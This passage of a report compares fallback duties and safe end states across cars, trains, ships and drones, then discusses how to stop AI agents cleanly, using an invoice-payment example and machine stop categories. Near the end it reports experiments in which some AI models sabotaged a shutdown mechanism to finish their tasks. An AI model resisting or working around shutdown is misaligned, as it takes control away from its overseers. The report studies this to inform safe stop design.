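A drone is not in a stable state until it is on the ground, whereas a ship that has lost its engine still floats. A winged drone has to keep moving, and without power it stays up only while it has height to lose. A multirotor, which flies on several propellers, can hover, but hovering drains its battery. A drone's fallback is therefore either to keep flying or to fall. Because nobody is on board, the people at risk are those below and those in other aircraft.

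The time available to act also depends on the type of drone. A winged drone can glide for a while after an engine failure. A multirotor with four propellers will usually fall soon after losing one, but a multirotor with eight can often still land.

### The remote pilot's duty

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has written standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft, and Fiji has issued a national version meant to conform to them. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft Part IV* (2025) makes the remote pilot-in-command responsible for the aircraft's safety from the moment it is ready to move until it has come to rest with its main engine off. Unlike the user of a level 3 car, a remote pilot has the duty for the whole flight.

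One pilot may hand control to another during the flight. The first pilot stays responsible until the second has confirmed control, and the first pilot's control station must be able to take the aircraft back if the handover fails.

In an emergency, the pilot must put the safety of people on the ground ahead of saving the aircraft. The pilot must also keep reassessing possible landing places during the flight, considering how many people are nearby, whether firefighters could get there, and any dangerous cargo. Because a remote pilot may see little of the ground near the aircraft, much of this depends on planning before take-off.

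The pilot can't make a failing drone safe without a working link. If the link becomes too poor to manage the flight safely and in time, the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji requires the pilot to deliberately put the aircraft into its lost-link state. The pilot gives up any remaining control, but automatic flight along a known path is probably safer than flying with long delays. If commands arrive three seconds late, a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 60 metres before each one reaches it.

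An aircraft that loses its control link must follow a "pre-programmed and predictable flight profile". Where aircraft must carry transponders (devices that identify them to radar), it sets its own to code 7400, which means lost link. The pilot must tell air traffic control as soon as practicable if controllers are managing the flight or it could affect aircraft they are managing. Controllers can then keep other traffic out of the way if they know where the aircraft will go.

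Under this arrangement, the operating company decides before take-off what the aircraft will do if something fails, the aircraft does it, and the pilot warns others. Like the master of an uncrewed ship, the pilot remains responsible for a craft that no longer responds to commands.

The drone's path after a lost link is not perfectly predictable, because its collision-avoidance system keeps working. *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026) describes proposed ICAO amendments that warn military pilots about this. (IFATCA is the international federation of air traffic controllers.) A fighter sent to investigate a silent drone may come close enough to make it turn away.

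ICAO's standards were due to apply from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, but they probably did not. Diotalevi reported in April that ICAO's technical commission had recommended a delay until November 2030 because it still had so much related material to process. ICAO's *Order of Business for the Fourth Meeting* (2026) put the amendment before its governing council on 27 March, and the Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) proposed that EU countries support it. Countries can still adopt such rules earlier, as Fiji did.

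The extra years could be useful. Diotalevi led a stress test of the panel's draft rules, a tabletop exercise that looked for gaps and unclear provisions. But at the request of ICAO's secretariat, it did not examine whether the rules were safe.

### What a drone can do after a lost link

A drone that has lost its control link can wait for the link to return, fly home, land somewhere else or end the flight at once. Designers usually program it to try these responses in roughly that order, starting with the least disruptive.

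Waiting works only if the link comes back, the drone has energy to spare, and the air around it is clear. It suits a dropout of a few seconds. But if a building is blocking the signal, the drone may hover until its battery is nearly empty, and climbing a little might work better.

Flying home needs a working navigation system, a height that clears every obstacle on the way, and a home point that is still a good place to land. A drone launched from a moving boat may return to open water. The drone also needs enough energy for the trip, which limits how long it can wait first:

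*longest wait = remaining flight time − distance home ÷ speed over the ground*

Suppose a drone is 4 km from home with eight minutes of battery left, and flies at 20 m/s through the air. In still air the trip home takes 200 seconds, so the drone can wait 280 seconds before heading back. Against a 10 m/s wind, it moves at only 10 m/s over the ground and needs 400 seconds, so it can wait only 80. A drone programmed to wait two minutes in all conditions would get home in still air but come down about 400 metres short in the wind.

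A drone can save energy by landing where it is or at a nearby site, but only if the ground there is suitable. A field may be fine, but a motorway or a school playground is not. The operator can choose landing sites along the route in advance, though there may be nobody there to keep people away. Some drones can also check the ground with a camera, if the camera still works and there is enough light.

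The last option is flight termination, which ends the flight immediately, for example by cutting the motors or releasing a parachute. It assumes that coming down at that point would do less harm than flying on, and that the termination system still works when other parts have failed. The system should also resist false signals, which would bring down a working drone. Making it easier to trigger reduces the risk that it fails when needed but increases the risk that it activates by mistake.

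As on a ship, a single cause can rule out several options. Radio interference that blocks both the link and satellite navigation may leave a drone unable to return home or hold its position, so that it has to land or terminate the flight. According to the Council of the European Union, ICAO's council is seriously concerned about interference with satellite navigation and expects more of it.

### How SORA divides up a flight

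European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to approve drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but do not need the kind of certification an airliner gets. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method, which matches the drone's position and condition to a set of procedures.

| Where the drone is | Condition | What the operator should do |
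|---|---|---|
| In the flight geography, the space planned for the flight | Normal | Follow normal procedures |
| In the contingency volume, a margin around that space | Abnormal, but the operation is still under control | Follow contingency procedures, such as steering back, returning home or landing at a planned site |
| Outside both | Out of control | Follow emergency procedures, such as terminating the flight, and start the emergency response plan |

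An operator should respond as soon as something has clearly gone wrong, even if the drone is still within its boundaries, as when a motor fails in the middle of the flight geography. The boundaries set a definite latest point for acting. A car has no such point when its software has to determine whether lane markings have faded too much. Navigation errors make it somewhat uncertain when the drone has reached a boundary, so the margins have to allow for them.

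The emergency response plan is meant to limit harm after control of the drone is lost, for example by warning air traffic control and calling the fire brigade. It covers part of the follow-up after a fallback, including when the drone comes down somewhere unplanned.

SORA adds a ground risk buffer around the contingency volume. A drone should come down in this buffer if its flight ends at the volume's edge. The operator has to consider the people in the buffer as well as those directly under the flight. In effect, the fallback under SORA may be a crash, and the operator should arrange in advance for it to happen where few people are.

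### How far a falling drone travels

Under the simplest rule, the buffer must be at least as wide as the drone's height above the ground, so a drone flying at 120 metres would need a buffer at least 120 metres wide. Whether this is enough depends on how far the drone moves forward while it falls.

If the motors stop and air resistance is ignored, a drone at height *h* with forward speed *v* falls for √(2*h* ÷ *g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². During that time it keeps its forward speed, so

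*distance = v × √(2h ÷ g)*

A drone that fails at 120 metres while flying at 20 m/s falls for about 4.95 seconds and travels about 99 metres horizontally, so it lands inside the buffer with 21 metres to spare.

The drone covers those 21 metres in about one second. If a person has to notice that it has crossed the boundary, decide to end the flight and press a button, the drone could easily land outside the buffer. The operator therefore has to allow for reaction time when setting the margins, or use a system that cuts the motors automatically.

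The rule also fails for some combinations of height and speed.

| Height | Speed | Fall time | Distance travelled | Buffer equal to height | Is it wide enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 20 m/s | 4.9 s | 99 m | 120 m | Yes |
| 120 m | 30 m/s | 4.9 s | 148 m | 120 m | No |
| 50 m | 20 m/s | 3.2 s | 64 m | 50 m | No |
| 50 m | 10 m/s | 3.2 s | 32 m | 50 m | Yes |

The buffer is wide enough only when *h* is at least 2*v*² ÷ *g*, which is about 82 metres at 20 m/s. A drone flying at that speed below this height lands outside the buffer. It travels less far as it falls than it would from higher up, but the buffer shrinks faster with height than that distance does. SORA uses the rule as a starting point and calls for a more careful calculation when an escaped drone could do more damage.

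Air resistance slows a tumbling multirotor and usually shortens the distance it travels. But cutting a winged drone's motor may only turn it into a glider. If it glides ten metres forward for each metre of height, it could travel 1,200 metres from a height of 120 metres. Its termination system must therefore also stop the glide, for example by moving the control surfaces to force a steep spiral.

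A parachute softens the impact, but it also slows the fall, so the drone drifts farther in the wind. A drone descending at 5 m/s from 120 metres is in the air for 24 seconds, and an 8 m/s wind would carry it 192 metres. That is well outside the simple buffer, so an operator who adds a parachute to protect people below may have to keep people out of a larger area, or show that the slower impact makes this unnecessary.

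### The fly-away at Goodwood in 2019

All these calculations assume that the flight ends when someone tries to end it. On 4 July 2019, at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex, an Alauda Airspeeder Mk II kept flying after someone tried to end its flight. It was a 95 kg demonstrator for a planned series of crewed flying race cars.

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the remote pilot lost control of the drone during a demonstration flight, confirmed the loss and then used the kill switch, which had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) and entered controlled airspace at a holding point for flights arriving at Gatwick Airport. When its battery ran out, it fell into a crop field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its designated operating area. Nobody was hurt. Silicon UK's *Drone 'Entered Gatwick Airspace' After Losing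 Control* reported that the drone had flown on for about four and a half minutes.

AAIB investigators could not establish why the pilot lost control, according to the accident summary *UAV, vicinity Goodwood West Sussex UK, 2019*. They found that the flight's approval was poorly done and included no assessment of the aircraft's airworthiness. Sampson (2021), in *AAIB slams Airspeeder for 'poor design and build quality'*, reported the investigators' criticism of the company. The AAIB also addressed 13 of its 15 recommendations to the Civil Aviation Authority, the regulator that approves such flights in Britain.

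The pilot had noticed the problem and made the right decision, but the kill switch failed. Nothing else could end the flight except the battery running down, so where the drone fell was a matter of luck.

The accident also shows how much a ground buffer depends on flight termination. A buffer as wide as the planned flight height is of little use once the drone can climb above that height. From 8,000 feet, the same rule would require a buffer of about 2.4 kilometres. The simple fall formula is also of little use there. It gives a fall time of 22 seconds, but at the descent rate in the accident summary, 5,000 feet per minute, the fall would take about 96 seconds. In that time, even a light wind of 5 m/s would move the drone 480 metres.

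SORA's requirements for keeping a drone contained become stricter when there is more to hit nearby. In the stricter cases, no single failure may take the drone beyond its ground buffer. A kill switch that shares a battery or a radio receiver with the flight controls might not meet this requirement. Someone also has to test the switch on the actual aircraft, because a switch that looks good in the application may not work.

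### From the pilot to the company in the United States

American rules still centre on an individual pilot. Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules requires the pilot or a chain of observers to keep most commercial drones in sight. Flying farther requires an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists package delivery, farming and infrastructure inspection among the intended uses. The rules would not allow drones to carry people. AirData's *Part 108* gives a weight limit of 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), compared with 55 pounds (25 kg) under Part 107, and says the new rules are for organisations rather than individual pilots.

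The proposal makes the operating company responsible and requires it to name an operations supervisor, who would be in charge of the company's flights as a whole, and a flight coordinator, who would oversee live flights and intervene when necessary. Because the drones would mostly fly themselves, the coordinator's job would be closer to a railway controller's than a pilot's.

Placing the duty on the company seems to suit lost link better than a rule about pilots. Once the link has gone, the outcome depends on the aircraft, its maintenance, the route and the programmed response. The company chooses all of these, while an individual employee may have chosen none of them. The risk is that responsibility becomes vague inside the company. At Lewisham, the railway had plenty of staff with job titles, but nobody declared the trains stranded. The named staff will therefore need specific duties, such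 as calling air traffic control within a set time after a drone stops responding.

Part of the proposal would also increase the company's responsibility. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. A pilot may find a drone hard to see, and the company can't steer it out of the way after a lost link. The FAA reopened the proposal for comments for two weeks from 28 January 2026, and Ryan reported that it particularly wanted views on these provisions. A later report by the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

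The FAA has not yet published the final Part 108 rule. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the agency sent it on 10 July to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews new regulations, without making its contents public. It was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The final rule may assign duties differently from the proposal. Until it takes effect, the remote pilot-in-command remains directly responsible for a flight under Part 107.

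## How do the four sectors compare?

The table combines binding rules, voluntary codes and common practice, so the details vary between countries.

| | Road | Rail | Sea | Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Level 3: the fallback user, then the car. Level 4: the car, with a company legally responsible in some countries | A driver or attendant up to grade 3; the system and control-centre staff at grade 4 | The master, working through remote operators, crew and the ship's systems | The remote pilot; the operating company under the proposed US rules |
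| What triggers it | A failure, or leaving the operational design domain | A failure, a fire, or a stop that lasts too long | Leaving the operational envelope | A failure, a lost link, or leaving the planned airspace |
| Time allowed | At least 10 seconds for the user under UN Regulation 157; no fixed figure in the UN's 2026 rules | Braking is immediate; British guidance treats a train as stranded if it is unlikely to move within 10 to 15 minutes | "Ample time", with no figure | No general figure; height and battery set the limit |
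| Required end state | A stop, usually with no fixed place | A stop, or the next station if there is a fire in a tunnel | A state planned in advance, such as lying at anchor | A landing, or a crash where few people are |
| How long that state stays safe | Perhaps minutes in a traffic lane, longer on the shoulder | Hours as regards collisions, but less for crowded passengers | Minutes to days, depending on the water and weather | Indefinitely on the ground, unless the drone is in the way or on fire |
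| If the duty-holder cannot act | The car stops itself | The brakes apply, but people must do the rest | The ship enters a fallback state itself | The drone follows its programmed path or ends the flight |
| Who recovers the system | The user, company staff or a tow truck | Controllers, local staff or a rescue train | Remote operators, a crew or a tug | The operating company, with the emergency services after a crash |

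Of the four sectors, only cars have a fixed number of seconds for a person to take over. That allowance has to be compared with the time before the car reaches a hazard. Ten seconds may be ample on an empty motorway, but they don't help if an obstacle is three seconds away.

### When can someone carry out the duty?

A person or system can carry out a fallback duty only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time before harm*

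The time to act runs until the danger has passed, so it includes braking or steering away. If the time needed exceeds the time available, assigning someone the duty settles who gets the blame but doesn't prevent the harm. This also applies to slow emergencies. At Lewisham, the first passenger climbed out of the stranded train before the signalling staff could get it moving.

| | Level 3 user | Remote worker whom a car asks for help |
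|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hear, see or feel the transition demand | Receive the request, once a worker is free |
| Understand | Look up and work out what is happening | Study the camera images and the car's question |
| Act | Put down any device, then steer or brake | Send advice, which the car checks and carries out |
| Time before harm | Depends on speed and the distance to the hazard | Long if the car is parked, short if it is blocking a junction |

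A backup also takes time. If the user doesn't respond, a level 3 car at 130 km/h may need 19 seconds to stop under UN Regulation 157, so the full sequence works only when the harm is at least 19 seconds away. If the harm is closer, the car has to act without waiting for the user.

### How quickly drivers take over

The largest body of evidence on takeover time comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and covered cars at level 2 and above. In each study, researchers measured the time from a takeover request or a hazard on the road to the driver's first response, such as braking, steering or pressing a button.

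The studies produced 520 average times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between the averages, so it understates how much individual drivers differ.

A second task slowed drivers mainly when it occupied their hands. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a hands-free visual task added 0.29 seconds. One likely reason is that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing the request. In a smaller group of studies, drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task.

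The long averages may reflect generous time limits rather than slow drivers. When drivers had more time, they took 1.35 seconds longer on average. The average of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can respond from how fast they choose to, and advise engineers to give drivers enough time rather than minimize the average.

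The 2.72-second average is well under ten seconds, but the first two terms of the inequality may be longer than the measured times suggest. A driver can touch the brake before understanding the situation, and some of the studies found responses that were fast but dangerous.

Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. The overall average takeover time was 2.54 seconds without a handheld device and 3.61 seconds with one. If individual times are skewed towards long values (a log-normal distribution) and their standard deviation is half their mean, roughly the ratio in the countdown experiment, about one driver in 1,200 would need more than ten seconds without a device, and about one in 120 with one. Adding about a second to the average would therefore make late takeovers ten times as common. In these cases, a working level 3 car would start to stop, possibly in a motorway lane,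 but wouldn't necessarily crash.

The averages behind this calculation exclude the most important group, people who never responded. Only five of the studies used real cars. Drivers may hurry less in simulated danger, which would lengthen the times, but most studies tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. A real level 3 user might get the first request after months of uneventful trips.

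The evidence on traffic is also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when they had to consider other road users, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found shorter take-over times in heavier traffic. Heavy traffic may make a situation harder to understand but also give drivers a reason to hurry.

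None of this establishes that ten seconds is safe. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a general time limit, but they support a narrower rule that drivers should not use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent.

### How many vehicles one remote worker supports

There is much less evidence about remote workers. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies that operate automated vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often remote workers step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None gave an official number of vehicles per worker either.

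They generally answered that their vehicles don't need a prompt reply to stay safe. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks should protect themselves if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. If a truck can always do this, a late answer delays the trip but doesn't create a danger. In terms of the inequality, the truck gives the worker more time by first moving to a safer place.

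Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That works out to roughly 43 vehicles per worker, but Waymo withheld its official ratio as confidential in its reply to the senator.

The workers wait in a shared pool rather than each watching 43 cars, and a car sends its request to whoever is free and qualified to answer. Waymo told the senator that an answer arrives on average in "a matter of seconds", and that the car usually resolves the issue itself before then.

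Waymo's figures also imply that remote staff spend at most 1.8 minutes per trip on average, since seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week and the fleet provides about 400,000 trips in that time. They therefore cannot be supervising most of the driving. But a few seconds of advice could be essential on a particular trip, and only the figures that the companies withheld would show how often that happens.

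The average answer time is a poor guide to how quickly remote workers answer in an emergency. They also do simple jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean, which may bring the average down, and only a specially trained team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the US. If that holds for every shift, the team has at most about 35 people on duty, or one for every 86 vehicles.

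A sudden rush of requests makes the wait much longer:

*longest wait ≈ number of requests × time per request ÷ number of workers*

Waymo's cars had to queue for remote help during the San Francisco power cut. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once and each request took 30 seconds (both invented figures), the last car would wait about seven minutes for one of 70 workers. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more people or reduce the number of available cars. That helps when demand builds gradually, but less when hundreds of cars already on the road stop together.

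Transmission delays are small compared with these waits. Waymo reported typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in the half second a signal takes to reach a foreign centre and return. This delay matters a lot for steering a car remotely, but much less for advising one that has stopped. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard setting a limit for remote advice.

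A successful fallback must meet the time condition, but a prompt answer can still be wrong. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had assured the senator that their systems would reject unsafe advice.

Ratios of operators to machines don't transfer easily from one sector to another. A remotely driven train needs its own driver, while a Waymo car needs a person only occasionally. The ship code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but the IMO wants enough operators to respond effectively to emergencies and a way to pass alerts between workstations. For fallback, the useful figure is how many people are free to respond when several machines fail at the same time.

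### Does the duty pass to the machine when people are out of reach?

In the table, the machine appears to take over the fallback duty wherever a person may be unreachable. Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also told the senator that their cars can reach a safe state without a connection.

Level 2 cars are a clear exception. The driver has the fallback duty even when asleep or ill. Some of these cars can stop themselves, but that doesn't change who has the duty.

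On railways, automation takes over only part of the fallback duty. The brakes can stop a train when nobody responds, but people still have to handle any evacuation and decide whether the train should move again.

The San Francisco power cut is a less obvious exception. The remote workers could not be reached because they were busy, which is harder for a car to detect than a lost link.

A person is often legally responsible even when the machine takes the action. This is true of the master of an uncrewed ship, the pilot of a drone and, in Britain, a user-in-charge who does not respond.

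Markey's office makes the more basic objection that a car asking for help is already unsure what to do, so it may also be unsure how to reach a safe place if the connection then fails. The companies can reply that stopping is usually easier than continuing the trip, though it isn't always. Waymo told the senator that its cars are meant to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person confirms it. Acting without a person avoids depending on the connection, but it is safer only if the machine can recognise when it should stay still. In the Cruise case, pulling over was the mistake that injured the pedestrian.

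Rules and designs usually have the machine take the immediate action when a person might not respond, but they often leave legal responsibility, and almost everything after that action, with people.

### Do the rules cover what happens afterwards?

The inequality applies again once the machine has reached its end state:

*time until help arrives and finishes its work ≤ time the end state stays safe*

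Road rules are much clearer about the first inequality than about this one. UN Regulation 157 specifies the timing of the handover and the stop, but not how soon someone must collect the car. The UN's 2026 rules have the same weakness. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the proposed text referred to remote roles 19 times but defined only remote termination. It is hard to give remote staff a duty of care when the rules don't define their jobs.

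Companies have filled the gap in different ways, as their replies to the senator show:

- Waymo's emergency team deals with the police and arranges towing. It can also prompt a stopped car to creep on to the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training.
- Motional may send field staff if it can't resolve a problem remotely, and the car waits in its minimal risk condition.
- Tesla lets a remote worker drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive.

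Tesla's approach may clear a blocked road sooner, but it brings back the delay problem that remote advice avoids. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, so the low speed limit is important.

The ship code is the strongest exception, because its fallback response includes both the wait for recovery and the recovery itself. After a security incident that cuts off communications, IMO wants a ship to be able to maintain its fallback state until it has a secure connection again. This makes sense for a vessel that can drift into danger while it waits, although the code sets no minimum time that the fallback state must last.

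Rail and air are partial exceptions. British railways had guidance on stranded trains but had not made clear who should apply it. A drone operator's emergency response plan covers calling for help but may not cover recovering the aircraft. Even on the road, the EU requires manuals for self-parking cars to name the people responsible.

California's two-minute limit for directing cars out of an emergency area comes closest to specifying both who must act and by when, but the law sets no similar deadline for towing a car that can't move.

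## What would a minimal risk condition be for an AI agent?

"Stopped" is a poor definition of a safe state for an AI agent, because its effects can keep spreading through other people's computers, bank accounts and inboxes after it stops. A car in a minimal risk condition may be in the way, but it is no longer doing anything.

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to have a stop function that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", but does not define that state. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none specifies what a safe halt involves.

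### Why stopping an agent does not stop its effects

An agent has at least two parts. A model produces a request, such as one to send an email, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. The two usually run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene, and intervening at any one of them leaves something running or unfinished.

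| What someone stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| The model's output | The program carries out requests it has already received |
| Access to one tool | The program retries, or finds another route |
| The server running the program | The program starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The program continues with the requests already issued |
| The supply of chips | Chips that the operator already has keep working |
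| The electricity | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may destroy the logs |

Even a stop at all six would not affect what the agent has already done elsewhere. A customer's new address may be in the billing system but not yet in the delivery system. A newsletter the agent scheduled will still go out. A supplier who received an order will start making the goods.

Helper agents add to the problem. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that produces a financial report by delegating the news search, document reading and calculations to three other agents. If someone stops only the coordinating agent, the other three may keep producing results that nobody will collect.

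### Two hundred invoices

An invented example shows why it matters how an agent stops. A company's agent has to pay 200 invoices of 1,000 euros each. For each invoice, it sends a bank transfer, then marks the invoice "paid" in the company's ledger once the bank has accepted the transfer. It starts the next invoice without waiting for the bank, so the marks run slightly behind the transfers. Someone stops the agent after 120 transfers and 115 marks.

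At that moment 115 invoices are paid and marked, and 80 are untouched. The other five are paid, but the ledger shows them as unpaid. The loss would come later, if an employee or a restarted agent paid every unmarked invoice and so paid those five twice.

| How the agent stops | Transfers | Marks | Open to double payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It freezes at once | 120 | 115 | 5 invoices, 5,000 euros |
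| It freezes, and someone restores the ledger to its starting state | 120 | 0 | 120 invoices, 120,000 euros |
| It makes five more marks and then stops | 120 | 120 | None |

Rollback, which restores an earlier recorded state, is by far the worst choice here, even though it sounds cautious. It undoes only half of each payment, because it returns the ledger to its state that morning but doesn't reverse the payment at the bank.

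Making the five marks brings the task to a safe point, a step after which stopping leaves no other system in an inconsistent state. The company chose a faster agent that is more expensive to stop than one that finishes each invoice before starting the next. The slower agent would reach a safe point 200 times, and freezing it would never expose more than 1,000 euros.

The order of the two steps also matters. If the agent updated the ledger before sending the transfer, a freeze could leave five suppliers marked as paid when they had not been. That may be the better mistake, since an unpaid supplier will complain and one paid twice might not.

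Letting the agent make five more marks carries a risk that the table leaves out, because someone has just stopped the agent, perhaps for a good reason. If it is faulty and marks the wrong invoices, five paid invoices could be paid again and five unpaid ones look paid, which puts 10,000 euros at risk instead of 5,000. If it has been sending the money to a thief's account, the extra marks make the theft harder to notice.

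Suppose *q* is the chance that someone would pay the five invoices again without checking, *f* is the chance that the agent is faulty, and *D* is the loss a faulty agent could still cause. Letting it finish is better when

*f × D < q × 5,000 euros*

If *q* is 20%, the right-hand side is 1,000 euros. An agent that can now only write in the ledger might cause a loss of 10,000 euros, so it should finish if the chance of a fault is below 10%. If it can still send transfers, it could also misdirect the remaining 80,000 euros. The possible loss is then 90,000 euros, and the agent should finish only if the chance of a fault is below about 1.1%. The company should therefore cut off the agent's access to the bank before deciding anything about the marks.

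The probability of a fault also depends on why the agent was stopped. A fault is unlikely if an employee stopped it because the month's budget had run out, but 10% is probably too low an estimate if the agent was behaving strangely.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The actions in the example differ in how fully they can be undone. The sorting below is this report's own proposal, although compensation is an old idea in database engineering.

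| Kind of action | What someone can do about it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state | A "paid" mark in the ledger |
| Compensable | Offset the effect with a new action | A bank transfer, which the supplier can refund |
| Irreversible | Nothing that makes up for it in full | An email that shows one supplier another's prices |

An action can move from one kind to another. A transfer to a supplier is reversible while the bank holds the money and compensable once the supplier has it. If the recipient is a thief who has emptied the account, the transfer is irreversible in practice. Deleting a file is reversible as long as a backup exists.

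A reversible action isn't always safe to reverse. All 115 marks can be removed, but each records a transfer that can't be reversed, so removing the marks while the transfers stand creates most of the 120,000-euro exposure. A sensible rule is to reverse an action only together with whatever depends on it or whatever it records.

The best time to stop is before an irreversible action, and delays can make that easier. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a deleted file would stay recoverable for a time. He would limit the requirement to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay.

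A one-hour hold on transfers would give the company another way to stop. The company could cancel the five unmarked transfers without the agent's help, leaving 115 transfers and 115 marks. Five suppliers would be paid a little later.

### Machines that need a sequence to stop

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which Perez uses as a precedent, defines three categories of stop for machines. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. A controlled stop can be quicker than cutting the power, because a motor can often brake a heavy spinning drum sooner than friction would.

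The closest thing an agent has to power is its permissions, which are the passwords and digital keys that let its program use a bank account or a database. If permissions stand in for power, which is also this report's own proposal, the categories translate as follows.

| Category | For a machine | For an agent | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power | Withdraw all permissions at once | Five marks are missing |
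| 1 | Controlled stop, then cut the power | Reach a safe point, then withdraw permissions | The agent makes five marks and loses access |
| 2 | Controlled stop, power stays on | Reach a safe point and keep permissions | The agent makes five marks and could start paying again |

Category 2 is convenient for a short pause, but a software error or an attacker could restart the agent with full access to the bank. Category 1 needs a deadline. If the agent hasn't reached a safe point within, say, a minute, it should lose its permissions anyway.

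An agent could offer both a category 0 and a category 1 stop. Perez describes a similar choice on escalators, between a "glide stop" for ordinary use, which gently brings the steps to a halt within 60 inches (1.5 metres), and an emergency stop, which takes effect at once and can injure riders.

The escalator is the simplest of his four paradigms of interruption:

- **The simple stop**, as on an escalator. Anyone can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is generally safe.
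- **The sequenced shutdown**, as in a chemical plant. An abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a leak of toxic gas, so trained operators and automatic systems shut the plant down in a fixed order.
- **The networked stop**, as on a railway. Stopping one train affects the others, so people have to coordinate it.
- **Agentic AI**, where different companies control different parts and the system itself may work around the stop.

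Stopping the invoice run is like shutting down the chemical plant, a comparison Perez makes for agents in general. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. Because the run also involves the bank and the suppliers, it is somewhat like the railway too.

Unlike the machines in the plant or on the railway, an AI agent might misuse the time it gets to finish. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete their task, in up to 97% of runs. Those tests were artificial, and the rate was much lower, about 16%, in a benchmark with more ordinary situations. Even so, an agent that might resist a stop shouldn't decide how much tidying up remains.

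Aviation provides an example of a narrower exception for unfinished work. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it banned flights immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". The exception covered only flights that were dangerous to abandon. An exception for the agent could be just as narrow, covering five marks on five named invoices.

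### When a surgical robot stops

Surgeons have much longer experience with machines that stop partway through a task. If a robot halts during an operation, the patient is left on the table with the procedure unfinished. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013 about robotic systems for minimally invasive surgery.

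A first version of the study, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), counted 10,624 reported events. In 1,104 of them (10.4%), the surgical team interrupted the procedure. Teams restarted the system in 3.1% of all events, changed to non-robotic techniques in 7.3%, and postponed the operation in 2.5%. These add up to more than 10.4% because some teams did more than one, such as restarting the system and then changing technique.

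In about 70% of the interruptions, therefore, the people in the room finished without the robot. They could do this because they could still operate another way. A company whose agents pay all its invoices may, after a few years, have nobody who remembers how to reconcile the ledger with the bank by hand.

The percentages are shares of reported events, so they don't show how often robots fail in surgery. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, gives an estimated 1.75 million robotic procedures for the same period. That is roughly one reported interruption per 1,600 procedures, and others probably went unreported.

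### What OpenAI proposed in 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) discusses tasks left half-finished when an agent is shut down. In its example, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people, and someone shuts it down after it has sent two invitations, so two people expect a meeting that may never happen.

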